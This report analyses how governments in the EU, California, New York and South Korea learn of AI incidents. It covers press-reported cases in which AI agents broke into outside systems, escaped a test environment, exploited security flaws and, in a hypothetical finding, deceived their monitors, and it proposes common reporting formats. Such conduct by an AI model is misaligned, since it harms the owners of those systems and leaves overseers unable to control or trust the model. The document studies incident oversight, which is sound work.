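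The record is vaguer about which American authorities were told. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, which may or may not have included Cal OES. A Cal OES official discussed the break-in at a legislative hearing on 10 August, so the office knew about it by then, though perhaps only from the news.

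California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". The quotation comes from Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), an e-commerce newsletter's summary of a POLITICO report. Bonta had a channel to OpenAI outside SB 53, because when he cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, he signed an agreement with the company that committed it to certain security measures. His remark does not make clear whether OpenAI contacted his office or his office contacted OpenAI.

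Attorneys general from fifteen other states wrote to OpenAI after the break-in. They demanded that it preserve all relevant documents, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the tests that had led to the breach until it could show they were safe. The group did not include New York or Illinois, whose reporting laws take effect in 2027.

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, one of the fifteen, wrongly states in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the model mainly responsible was for internal use only. A direct report from OpenAI might have prevented the mistake.

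### Anthropic's three cases

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. An official told reporters the next day that the Commission already knew. Officials also said that day that both developers would send more information and that the Commission might follow up more formally.

Both notices reached Brussels before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. So neither company was responding to an immediate threat of a fine, though both knew the date was close.

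Anadolu Agency, the Turkish news service, reported that the tests involved dated back to April. If the earliest break-in happened that month, three to four months passed before Anthropic told the public. The available dates do not show when Anthropic found out, so it may have discovered the break-ins late, or known of them and waited.

### DseWiki and RubyGems: outsiders found the activity

Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, to store results and leave links and answers for later agents. EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* reports that four researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents. Visitors could already edit the wiki, so "break-in" describes this case only loosely, but some agents also tried to exploit the site's security flaws.

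The researchers published their findings on Friday 4 September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks.

On Monday 7 September, Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report about the wiki, but he would not say when. The date matters more here than in the other cases. If OpenAI filed the report in August, the Commission knew about something the company was keeping from the public. If it filed over the weekend, the researchers had in effect forced the company to report, and officials learned of the episode no earlier than anyone who read the news.

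The press accounts also conflict over whether OpenAI reported DseWiki. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that it had not. But CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, which carries a Reuters story, and EFE both cite Regnier as confirming that it had, and EFE quotes him saying that the Commission had received the report. His on-the-record statement is better evidence. Euractiv may have meant that OpenAI did not report the episode before the researchers published, which would be compatible with his statement.

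Euractiv reported mainly on another incident, for which its evidence is stronger. In May, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry from which programmers download software. Independent security researchers disclosed this on 11 September and said that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal report.

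OpenAI disputed how serious the episode was. It said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm claims that they had exploited flaws. If so, there was little to report. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the EU's term "serious incident" rather narrowly, since it notified the AI Office about Hugging Face, apparently the company's worst known incident. The DseWiki report complicates that inference, because OpenAI did file a report on an episode in which nobody had demonstrated measurable harm.

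### The Australian Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The incident was public by 23 September. California later sued OpenAI, alleging that the company's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

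Unlike the Commission or Cal OES, Australia owned the system that the agent had entered, so OpenAI had the same reason to contact it as to contact Hugging Face. A government can receive this kind of notice without any AI law, but only if the agent happens to enter one of its systems.

### The dates side by side

All dates are in 2026. "Unknown" means that no public date or confirmation has been found, so a report may still exist.

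| Event | Activity | Company aware | European Commission | Cal OES | MSIT | Other authorities | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 21 July, on an official's account | Unknown | Unknown | Law enforcement, by 16 July, from the victim | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Three companies (Anthropic) | From April | Unknown | Before 30 July | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July, by Anthropic |
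| DseWiki (OpenAI) | 11 May–2 July | Reportedly weeks before 5 September | Report confirmed 7 September, date of receipt unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 4 September, by researchers |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | May | Unknown | No formal report by 18 September | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 11 September, by researchers |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | August | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Australian government, 10 September | By 23 September |

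These dates are enough to calculate some of the delays. Where the record gives only a month, the delay is given as a range from the shortest possible to the longest.

| Event | Start of activity to company awareness | Awareness to first dated notice from the company | Start of activity to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | About 1 day (Commission) | 5 days (Hugging Face), 10 days (OpenAI) |
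| Three companies | Unknown | Unknown | 91–120 days |
| DseWiki | Unknown | Unknown | 116 days |
| RubyGems | Unknown | Unknown | 103–133 days |
| Medicare portal | 32–91 days | 10–40 days (Australia) | 114 days at most |

The public heard about the Hugging Face break-in within a week because the company noticed it and disclosed it. In three of the other cases, at least three months passed before the public heard, and the Medicare incident may have taken as long.

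In the two cases with enough dates to compare, OpenAI probably took longer to notice the activity than to tell a government afterwards. A reporting deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of the activity can shorten only the time it then takes to report. Even if New York's 72-hour limit had applied, Australia would not have been told before August.

The Commission received quick notice of the Hugging Face incident, undated notice of the DseWiki incident and no formal report on the RubyGems incident, though one company was responsible for all three. Severity and timing may partly explain the difference. OpenAI was about to publish its own account of the Hugging Face incident, whereas outsiders published first on the other two.

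The contrast between the Commission's column and those of Cal OES and MSIT is much harder to interpret. Regnier takes questions at a daily press briefing and was willing to confirm that a report existed, but journalists can't get California's incident reports through public-records requests. The cells may be empty because officials didn't disclose the reports they received, rather than because the companies didn't send any.

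The table is also limited to events that somebody made public. On 20 July, for instance, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model after the model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. KQED does not say whether any government was told.

Private plaintiffs have since listed more cases. On 12 November four organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they cite press reports that agents:

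- tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library;
- submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police;
- bypassed a paywall to reach the state of Georgia's vote-count data.

The plaintiffs allege that developers were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous attacks and similar losses of control. No court has tested the claim, and an event under investigation may prove harmless. But if even a small share of those events involved outside systems, the five events in the table are a poor sample of those governments might have heard about.

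### The AI Office asks for more

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, within a month of gaining the power to do so, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered model security, independent external testing, and monitoring after release. Another set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies and was unrelated to the break-ins.

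A request of this kind has legal force. Officials must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information they require, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then run its own evaluation of a model. A request therefore lets officials choose the questions, which an incident report does not.

OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of these requests. Constantin reports that the AI Office had found the documents they had already supplied voluntarily insufficient. Her source is Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and she notes that her own outlet had not verified the claim. It is unclear whether the two companies received the requests in August or later, but the topics match those of the August set.

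Euronews describes the Commission as investigating the two companies, which is accurate in the everyday sense of the word, but Mondaq classes information requests as a preliminary tool used before formal proceedings. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in Lisbon in November that the first steps are always requests for information and that investigations could follow.

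KQED reported that in July only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. By October the Commission's concern extended beyond these two companies. On 9 October, Virkkunen cited incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that test models when speaking to the AI Act's panel of scientific experts, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

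The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second, more specific round of questions on Friday 6 November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had taken place in Europe and which models were involved. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen explaining that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

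Virkkunen's account is the strongest evidence on how well notification worked, because it comes from the government with the most confirmed reports. Individual reports had reached Brussels, yet four months after the Hugging Face incident the Commission still had to ask for a basic count. Virkkunen had a reason to describe this gap, since it justified the new questions, but she had little to gain from admitting that she learned of incidents from newspapers.

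### OpenAI's disclosure framework

When OpenAI acknowledged the DseWiki episode on 5 September, it promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, meaning actions by a model that its developer did not intend. It published the framework on 16 September. OpenAI said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, which relays a Reuters report. OpenAI disclosed further cases of misalignment in the same announcement.

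The promise to disclose even events of uncertain significance sets a lower threshold, on paper, than any of the laws. For example, an agent leaving notes on a stranger's wiki doesn't clearly meet the US or EU definition of an incident, but it does fall under the promise.

The framework is still OpenAI's own policy, so the company decides what counts as misalignment and can change the rules. Publishing an incident is also not the same as reporting it to a regulator. Two days after the framework appeared, Euractiv reported that the AI Office still had no formal report on the RubyGems incident, which OpenAI had already discussed publicly. OpenAI can inform every government at once through a public post, but the post doesn't oblige it to answer their questions about the event.

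### California's investigation and lawsuit

In September, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He also served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, which the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* and Mint date to September and IBTimes UK dates to October. On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, in what Mint calls the first suit by a state specifically over the alleged cyberattacks.

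The California Attorney General's two claims rely on general laws that do not depend on whether the break-in was a "critical safety incident". One uses the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other treats OpenAI's conduct as a public nuisance. Neither is brought directly under SB 53, the state law written for AI incidents.

The state alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The state also alleges that, in response to subpoenas, the company supplied only some public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" with high-level descriptions of selected incidents. The complaint's introduction does not name the recipients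 of those communications, so it does not show whether they included other governments.

Some accounts overstate what the figure of 80 means. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and Mint writes of at least 80 reported cyber incidents. IBTimes UK more carefully describes them as cases that OpenAI reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. A loss of control could be an agent that reached a forbidden website for a few seconds, or one that broke into a hospital. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of the 80 affected anyone else without details that the state says it lacks.

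Even so, the number is far larger than the handful of OpenAI incidents that had become public, and the Attorney General obtained it through an investigation. No published record shows that Cal OES had a comparable count.

OpenAI disputes that it withholds information. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson's statement to CNBC. OpenAI said it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misaligned activity by its models. It cited its technical report, an independent report it had commissioned, its notices to affected organisations, stronger safeguards and the disclosure framework. It argued that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI developer had identified, and said it would keep sharing information with the Attorney General's office.

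OpenAI and the state could both be partly right, because OpenAI has published a great deal about Hugging Face but little about the incidents in the state's complaint. In the passages of its statement that Smalley quotes, OpenAI mentions notifying affected organisations but not reporting to Cal OES or foreign regulators.

No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK reported the filing. The state wants an injunction, the return of money gained through unfair practices, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would come to $200,000 per defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, though. An injunction that changed how the company tests its models would cost it far more.

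## Does each government know what the others have been told?

Governments generally don't know what the others have been told. None of the four laws requires an office that receives a report to pass it to the other three, and only the EU's law expressly provides for sharing with a foreign government. California is allowed but not required to forward an incident report to the federal government. All four offices could therefore have accurate reports on the same finding without knowing that the others have them too. This can keep two governments from acting together even when each would act if it were sure the other would.

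### What each office may do with a report

In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act sets confidentiality rules, and Article 55 applies them to information that providers of models with systemic risk submit. Article 78, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and their own investigations. They must also delete data once they no longer need it.

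Paragraph 5 lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities in countries outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements, and the parties must already have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. Paragraph 4 preserves existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. The AI Office could perhaps warn MSIT, without handing over the company's report, that agents are editing their own logs. But paragraph 4 creates no new power, so the AI Office would need another legal basis for the warning.

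MSIT easily fits the description in paragraph 5 because it is a national ministry that administers an AI law. It is debatable whether Cal OES counts as a regulatory authority of a third country, since it belongs to a US state and coordinates emergencies. California's public-records exemption covers reports that developers submit under SB 53, but it is unclear whether it would cover a copy sent by the Commission. Another exemption might protect the copy, but the Commission would have to confirm that before sending anything.

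Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises Article 78 for not distinguishing public disclosure, which can expose a company to reverse engineering and competitive harm, from disclosure to a regulator bound to secrecy. The criticism applies less to sharing with foreign governments, which paragraph 5 treats separately. Still, an official who is unsure what the Article permits has little reason to risk sharing information.

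Under the section of California's SB 53 that Counsel Stack reproduces, Cal OES or the Attorney General "may transmit" critical safety incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They must first strongly consider any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. The list of recipients doesn't include foreign governments, and it probably doesn't include New York's DFS, since "state agencies" in a California statute normally means California's own.

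New York's clause is broader. From 1 January 2027, DFS may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026). The section does not define that phrase, which plainly covers Cal OES and the federal government and, read literally, could cover the EU or South Korea. DFS may weigh the severity of the incident, continuing risks and the need to coordinate with other agencies, and must consider sending reports to the state's Attorney General. A report that DFS passes on stays exempt from New York's public-records law, but New York cannot control whether the recipient's own law makes it public.

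The Korean statute seems to have no equivalent. Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists the statute's article headings, and none concerns the confidentiality of reports or sharing them abroad. Article 22 covers international cooperation, but it is in the chapter on developing the AI industry and also deals with overseas expansion. This is weak evidence, because an article may contain a relevant clause that its heading doesn't mention.

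Other Korean rules affect what officials may reveal. DataGuidance, a legal research service, reported that the bill behind the Act provided for up to three years in prison for disclosing confidential information learned on duty. But the Official Information Disclosure Act lets the public request documents that ministries have acquired as well as those they wrote. It exempts some trade secrets, but incident reports filed in South Korea may lack the specific protection they have in California and New York.

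| Office | May send an incident report to | Foreign governments | Documents on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Foreign regulators, under a confidentiality arrangement | Expressly allowed, on conditions | Same rules |
| Cal OES | Legislature, Governor, federal government, state agencies | Not mentioned | Internal-use summaries not in the sharing clause |
| DFS (from 2027) | "Other governmental entities" | Neither mentioned nor excluded | Internal-use summaries in the same clause |
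| MSIT | No specific provision apparent | No specific provision apparent | No specific provision apparent |

Both states will also publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents once a year, California from 1 January 2027 and New York from 1 January 2028. These reports can show how many incidents a state has reviewed, but they will be little help in matching one government's records with another's. If California's report mentions one case of deception, the AI Office cannot tell whether it already has that case on file.

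### Would Washington learn of a report made only to California?

The federal government would learn of a report made to California if Cal OES or the Attorney General decided to send it on. The California statute sets no deadline for that decision and does not specify which federal agency should receive the report. A copy sent to the Department of Homeland Security, for example, would not automatically reach CAISI, the federal office that tests AI models.

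Internal-use summaries are less likely to reach other governments. California's sharing clause omits them, and a separate provision requires Cal OES to limit access to staff with "a specific need to know". This matters most for Finding A, the unreleased model that can exploit unknown software flaws, because a summary may be the only document informing California about it before release. The clause doesn't forbid sharing a summary, but an official who wanted to share one would have to find authority elsewhere. In New York, DFS will have the authority to share them.

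An employee could also tell the US federal government directly, under SB 53's whistleblower protection. That protection covers only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*.

The companies told the federal government about Mythos Preview and Astra themselves, so it did not need California's reports. But if a company chose not to tell federal officials, they could have to rely on California choosing to share its reports.

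Sharing is often weak elsewhere too. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries as of 31 August 2026. Fewer than 30 per cent of them (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment also found marked gaps in the exchange of risk information across borders. It used only public information, so it would have missed a confidential agreement between two regulators.

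### Knowing, and knowing that others know

Suppose the AI Office and MSIT each receive a report on the same dangerous model. Both now know about the danger, a situation game theorists call mutual knowledge. But the AI Office may not know that MSIT has been told. Even if it does, MSIT may not know that the AI Office knows this.

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. An announcement in a meeting normally creates common knowledge, because everyone present hears it and sees the others hear it. Sending the same words in separate private letters creates only mutual knowledge, even if every letter arrives, because each recipient knows the fact but may not know that the others do.

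Knowing what other governments have been told makes no practical difference to a government whose best decision does not depend on what the others do. It matters when acting alone has disadvantages. For example, a government that restricts a model by itself deprives its own companies of a useful tool, while attackers abroad can still use the model against it.

### Why each government needs 60 per cent confidence

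To put numbers on this, imagine that Brussels and Seoul must each decide whether to restrict a dangerous model. Both have some power to do so. Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and MSIT can order a company to halt practices that break the Korean law, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*. SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable power. The payoffs are invented:

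| | Seoul restricts | Seoul does not restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Brussels restricts | Each gains 10 | Brussels loses 15, Seoul gets 0 |
| Brussels does not restrict | Brussels gets 0, Seoul loses 15 | Each gets 0 |

Let *p* be the chance, as Brussels sees it, that Seoul will restrict the model. If Brussels restricts the model, its expected result is 10*p* − 15(1 − *p*), or 25*p* − 15. That is better than the zero it gets by doing nothing only if *p* is above 0.6. Seoul's calculation is the same, so each government acts only if it thinks the other is more than 60 per cent likely to act.

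Each government does what it expects the other to do, so two outcomes are stable, one where both act and one where neither does. Common knowledge of the danger makes joint action possible, but both governments could still do nothing.

### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, shows why a few messages between the two capitals may not solve the problem. In his game, two players want to coordinate, but the best joint action depends on a fact that only one of them learns. When the riskier action is best, the informed player's computer automatically sends a message. The other computer automatically confirms receipt, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each player sees only how many messages their own computer has sent.

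Suppose that Brussels learns of dangerous findings, that a finding exists one time in five, and that each message has a 10 per cent chance of getting lost. Brussels never restricts a model without a finding. The reasoning then runs as follows:

1. Seoul has received nothing. There is about a 98 per cent chance that no finding exists, so Seoul does not act.
2. Brussels has a finding and has sent a message, but no confirmation has come. Either its message got lost (10 per cent) or the message arrived and the confirmation got lost (90 per cent of 10 per cent, or 9 per cent). The odds are 10 to 9 that Seoul heard nothing and will not act. Brussels therefore puts the chance of Seoul acting at 47 per cent at most, and holds back.
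3. Seoul has received the message and confirmed it, but has heard no more. By the same arithmetic, its confirmation probably got lost. That would leave Brussels in the position described in step 2, so Seoul holds back too.

The same argument applies after every later message, so neither government ever acts, even if both have known about the danger for hours and have exchanged dozens of confirmations. More reliable email doesn't help, because when the messages stop, a government's own last message is always slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply to it. The government's confidence that the other received that message therefore never reaches 50 per cent.

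The result depends on the payoffs. If a government lost 5 instead of 15 by acting alone, each would need only 33 per cent confidence, and Brussels could act in step 2. Rubinstein also found it hard to imagine that a real player with 17 messages on the screen would still hold back when the possible loss only slightly exceeded the possible gain.

The result of Rubinstein's game also depends on the players expecting confirmations, because a missing confirmation creates the doubt. If Brussels sent a single message and the system allowed no reply, Brussels would put the chance that Seoul had received it at 90 per cent. Seoul, on receiving it, would know that Brussels had the finding. Both could then reasonably act.

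### A line naming the other authorities

A company that reports to both governments can reduce this doubt without a chain of messages. Suppose each government has received a report but thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that the other has one. Suppose also that a government with a report would restrict the model 80 per cent of the time, and one without a report never would. Each government then sees a 40 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.8) that the other will restrict the model. Restricting it therefore has an expected result of −5, so neither government does.

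The company could add a line to each report: "We have sent this finding to the AI Office and to MSIT, and both reports contain this sentence." Officials who trust the company might then raise their estimate of the chance that the other office has its report to 95 per cent, since a report could still go astray. The chance that the other government will act becomes 0.95 × 0.8, or 76 per cent, and the expected result of restricting the model rises to +4. Both governments now have reason to act, though neither has learned anything new about the model.

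The end of the sentence matters. If only the report to Brussels had the line, Brussels would know that Seoul had heard, but Seoul would still put the chance of Brussels acting at 40 per cent and would hold back. Brussels would realise this and hold back too. When both reports contain the whole sentence, each government can see what the other has read about it. This still falls short of common knowledge, because a report may go unread. But *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) shows that sufficiently strong beliefs at every level can achieve much of what common knowledge does.

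The line cannot help if the other government is unwilling to act. Suppose a government that receives a report would restrict the model only half the time. Another government that was certain the report had been received would still estimate the chance of a restriction at 50 per cent.

The lists of report contents in the Code of Practice and the two US statutes do not include a line naming the other authorities told, though a company could add one voluntarily. The confidentiality rules limit what officials do with reports, so they should not normally prevent a company from saying whom it has told. Timing is a greater difficulty. In the earlier timetable for Finding B, the model that deceives its monitors, the AI Office's report can lawfully arrive up to six weeks after New York's is due. In that case, the New York report could name the AI Office only as an authority the company planned to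 tell. Naming the other authority also would not guarantee that the two offices had read the same explanation.

### When a government needs no partner

Governments sometimes restrict AI on their own. Future of Privacy Forum reports that in February 2025 South Korea's data protection authority announced a temporary suspension of new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over possible breaches of privacy law. The United States used export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. The loss of 15 is the wrong assumption in such cases. If a government gained 2 from restricting a model alone, for example because this protected users at home, it would do so whatever it expected others to do.

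Officials can also telephone each other, which Rubinstein's players cannot. Two officials can establish within a minute that both have heard of a finding and that each knows the other has. Article 78 may limit how much of a company's report an EU official can discuss on the call.

Public disclosure can inform many governments at once. Any government could read OpenAI's 7 August statement about Astra and assume that others had too. Within a day, the company's suspicion was close to common knowledge, but the detailed test results were not, because OpenAI had yet to publish them. An office can also let other governments know that it has been notified without releasing a report. When a Commission spokesperson publicly confirmed OpenAI's notification about Hugging Face on 23 July, officials in Sacramento and Seoul could learn that the company had contacted the Commission, but not what it had said.

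## How could the reports be made to agree?

Drug makers, device makers and banks already report single events to many authorities whose laws differ. Their regulators have variously agreed on a common form, a case number, the day a deadline starts, and a way for one regulator to warn another, without making the laws identical. Several of these could work for AI, and a company could adopt some without waiting for any government.

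### Drug safety: one case, one number

If a patient in Lyon develops liver failure after taking a new medicine, the manufacturer may have to report the case in Europe, the United States and Japan. Regulators in all three use the same electronic case report, called E2B after the guideline that defines it. The guideline comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which drug regulators and industry associations have agreed technical standards since 1990. E2B sets the data fields for the patient, the medicines, the reaction and the outcome, but each region can add its own requirements.

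ICH also defined when the deadline starts. A company has 15 calendar days to report a serious and unexpected reaction to an approved medicine. Day zero is the day anyone working for the company first learns of four things: an identifiable patient, an identifiable source, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. If a sales representative hears all four at a conference on 1 March, the report is due by 16 March, even if the safety department hears nothing until the 10th. The company does not have to establish first that the medicine caused the reaction. If it receives important new information, it has another 15 days to submit a follow-up report.

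Each case also has a worldwide number, made up of a country code, the name of the first sender and that sender's reference. Anyone who passes the case on keeps the number, so a regulator can recognise a follow-up report and avoid counting the same patient twice.

A shared case number doesn't link reports that people make independently. The doctor in Lyon may tell the French regulator while the patient tells the company, and if neither knows about the other's report, the case gets two numbers. Software can find only some of these duplicates. Norén, Orre and Bate (2005) tested a statistical method for detecting them in the World Health Organization's drug safety database. It found 63 per cent of the known duplicates, and 71 per cent of the pairs it flagged were real duplicates.

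The EU also tries to prevent duplicate reports. Since November 2017, drug companies have sent their European reports to one database, EudraVigilance, which forwards them to national regulators.

The clearest result of the common format is that governments can pool their records. The WHO database holds more than 30 million reports, which nobody could search together if each country recorded cases differently. The size of the database does not prove that the format has protected patients. A standing international body had to write the standard, and national laws had to make it compulsory. ICH finished the current version of E2B in the early 2010s, but the EU did not require it until June 2022.

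### Medical devices: regulators warn one another

Medical device regulators can warn each other about a danger that a company has reported to one of them. Suppose the maker of an insulin pump tells the Australian regulator that a fault can make the pump deliver too large a dose. The regulator assesses the report. If the danger is serious and the pump is sold elsewhere, the regulator can send a standard notice to regulators in other countries through an exchange run by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum. They can then check their own records and question the maker.

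The notice contains a regulator's assessment as well as the developer's account. If the developer gave a milder account to a regulator in another country, that regulator can see the difference. A common reporting form alone would not reveal it.

The exchange depends on trust and on legal permission to share. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, may give foreign regulators a company's confidential information if those regulators commit in writing to protect it. Many of the notices are also confidential, so outsiders can hardly measure how much harm the notices prevent.

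The EU, the United States and South Korea all belong to the forum, so their device regulators already have the kind of channel their AI offices lack. The AI Office could set up such a channel with MSIT under the confidentiality arrangements that the AI Act allows. California would probably need to amend SB 53 first, because the law's list of permitted recipients omits foreign governments.

### Finance: a common form without common deadlines

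The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, tried to standardise the contents of incident reports without changing the rules on when to report. Its *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) defines 87 items of information about cyberattacks and other operational failures. Authorities choose which of 39 optional items to require. The format does not set a common deadline or a common definition of a reportable incident.

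Some of its fields show which other authorities have been told, and AI reports have no line for this. Suppose a bank reports a failure to authority A, and later to authority B, which requires a report only at a higher level of damage. B's copy lists A as an earlier recipient. The next report goes to both authorities and names both. If A then forwards that report to authority C, C's copy identifies A as the sender.

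One report can go to several authorities at once only if they are all due the same type of report, such as an initial or a final one. A bank that owes one authority a first notice and another a full explanation still has to write two reports.

FIRE took three and a half years to develop. Finextra's *FSB consults on a common format for reporting of operational incidents* traces it from a report in October 2021 to a concept in April 2023, and the final version appeared in April 2025. Over 80 per cent of the items needed little or moderate design work, so authorities and firms spent their workshops on the rest. According to FSB (2025), concerns about confidentiality and legal liability led to changes during the consultation, and the number of items fell.

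There is little evidence yet of FIRE's results. The FSB cannot require its members to adopt it, and plans a workshop in 2027 to review their experience. Even if no authority adopts FIRE, a bank can use it to keep its own record and translate that record into each national form.

### Cybersecurity: one platform, and a count of the alternatives

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further by creating a single place to report. Since 11 September 2026, makers of software and connected devices have had to report severe security incidents and any flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. The maker sends an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report later. It files each one once, on a platform that ENISA runs. The filing reaches ENISA and one national response team at the same time, and that team passes it to its counterparts wherever the product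 is sold.

The platform could do this because one EU law binds every participating country. It is too new to show whether officials respond faster.

The United States has no such law. In 2023 a federal council set up to harmonise cyber reporting counted 45 reporting requirements in force, administered by 22 federal agencies. It recommended a model definition, deadline and form. To reduce duplication, a 2022 law on critical infrastructure had already exempted a company from reporting to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) if it reports substantially similar information to another federal agency within a similar time. The exemption applies only if the two agencies have an agreement and a working means of sharing the report, so that CISA still receives the information.

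### What would carry over to AI

A shared core of facts would be the easiest part to copy. It could contain the model's name and version, what the model did, when it acted, when someone noticed, any known harm, and whether the danger continues. Each office could then require an annex for anything else it needs, such as the legal reason for reporting in California or the root cause analysis in the EU.

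Several formats for reporting AI incidents already exist, but they differ on what a report is for. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the European Commission's format with proposals from the OECD and from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. The Commission asks for little about causes at first and leaves the definitive explanation to a final report, while the OECD and CSET ask for detailed categories of cause from the start. The OECD intends its framework as a global benchmark, but it defines an incident by harm that has occurred, so neither Finding A nor Finding B would count. CSET's proposal, unlike the OECD's, includes near misses.

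Sidhu and colleagues propose their own template. It labels each report as initial, follow-up or final, links the reports with an incident number, and lets the company mark dates and damage as known, estimated or unknown. Marking details this way would suit Finding B, where a company might have to report before it knows whether its model deceived it or its logging software failed.

The template fits other cases badly because it assumes a system already in use and requires a description of who was affected and how. The company would have nothing to enter for Finding A, a successful hacking test that harmed nobody. A common incident form could help governments compare accounts of Findings B and C, but they would still learn about Finding A mainly from risk documents, which have no common format.

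The template also has the body that receives the report assign the incident number, so one event reported to four bodies would get four numbers. The drug safety method would work better here, because the company would create one number before its first report and put it on every report. This would need no change in the law, since the company could write the number in the description field of any form. If a victim reported the same event separately, as Hugging Face did, officials would still have to match the two accounts.

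Starting every reporting deadline at the same point is harder, because the laws set the starting points. New York's is the closest to day zero. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes New York's reasonable-belief wording as stricter than California's. In the earlier timetable for Finding B, a shared starting point would cut the gap between the two states' reports from 22 days to 12.

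Day zero also works in drug safety because its four conditions are easy to check. An AI version might require an identifiable model, a source such as a log or a witness, a description of what the model did, and a reason to suspect danger. The last condition is the most open to dispute, because a company can recognise liver failure as serious much more easily than it can tell whether a falsified log shows an increased risk of catastrophe.

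The rule that any employee's knowledge starts the reporting deadline running would matter for AI companies too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. None of these incidents were cases of dangerous behaviour, but they suggest that a safety team may not be the first to hear of one.

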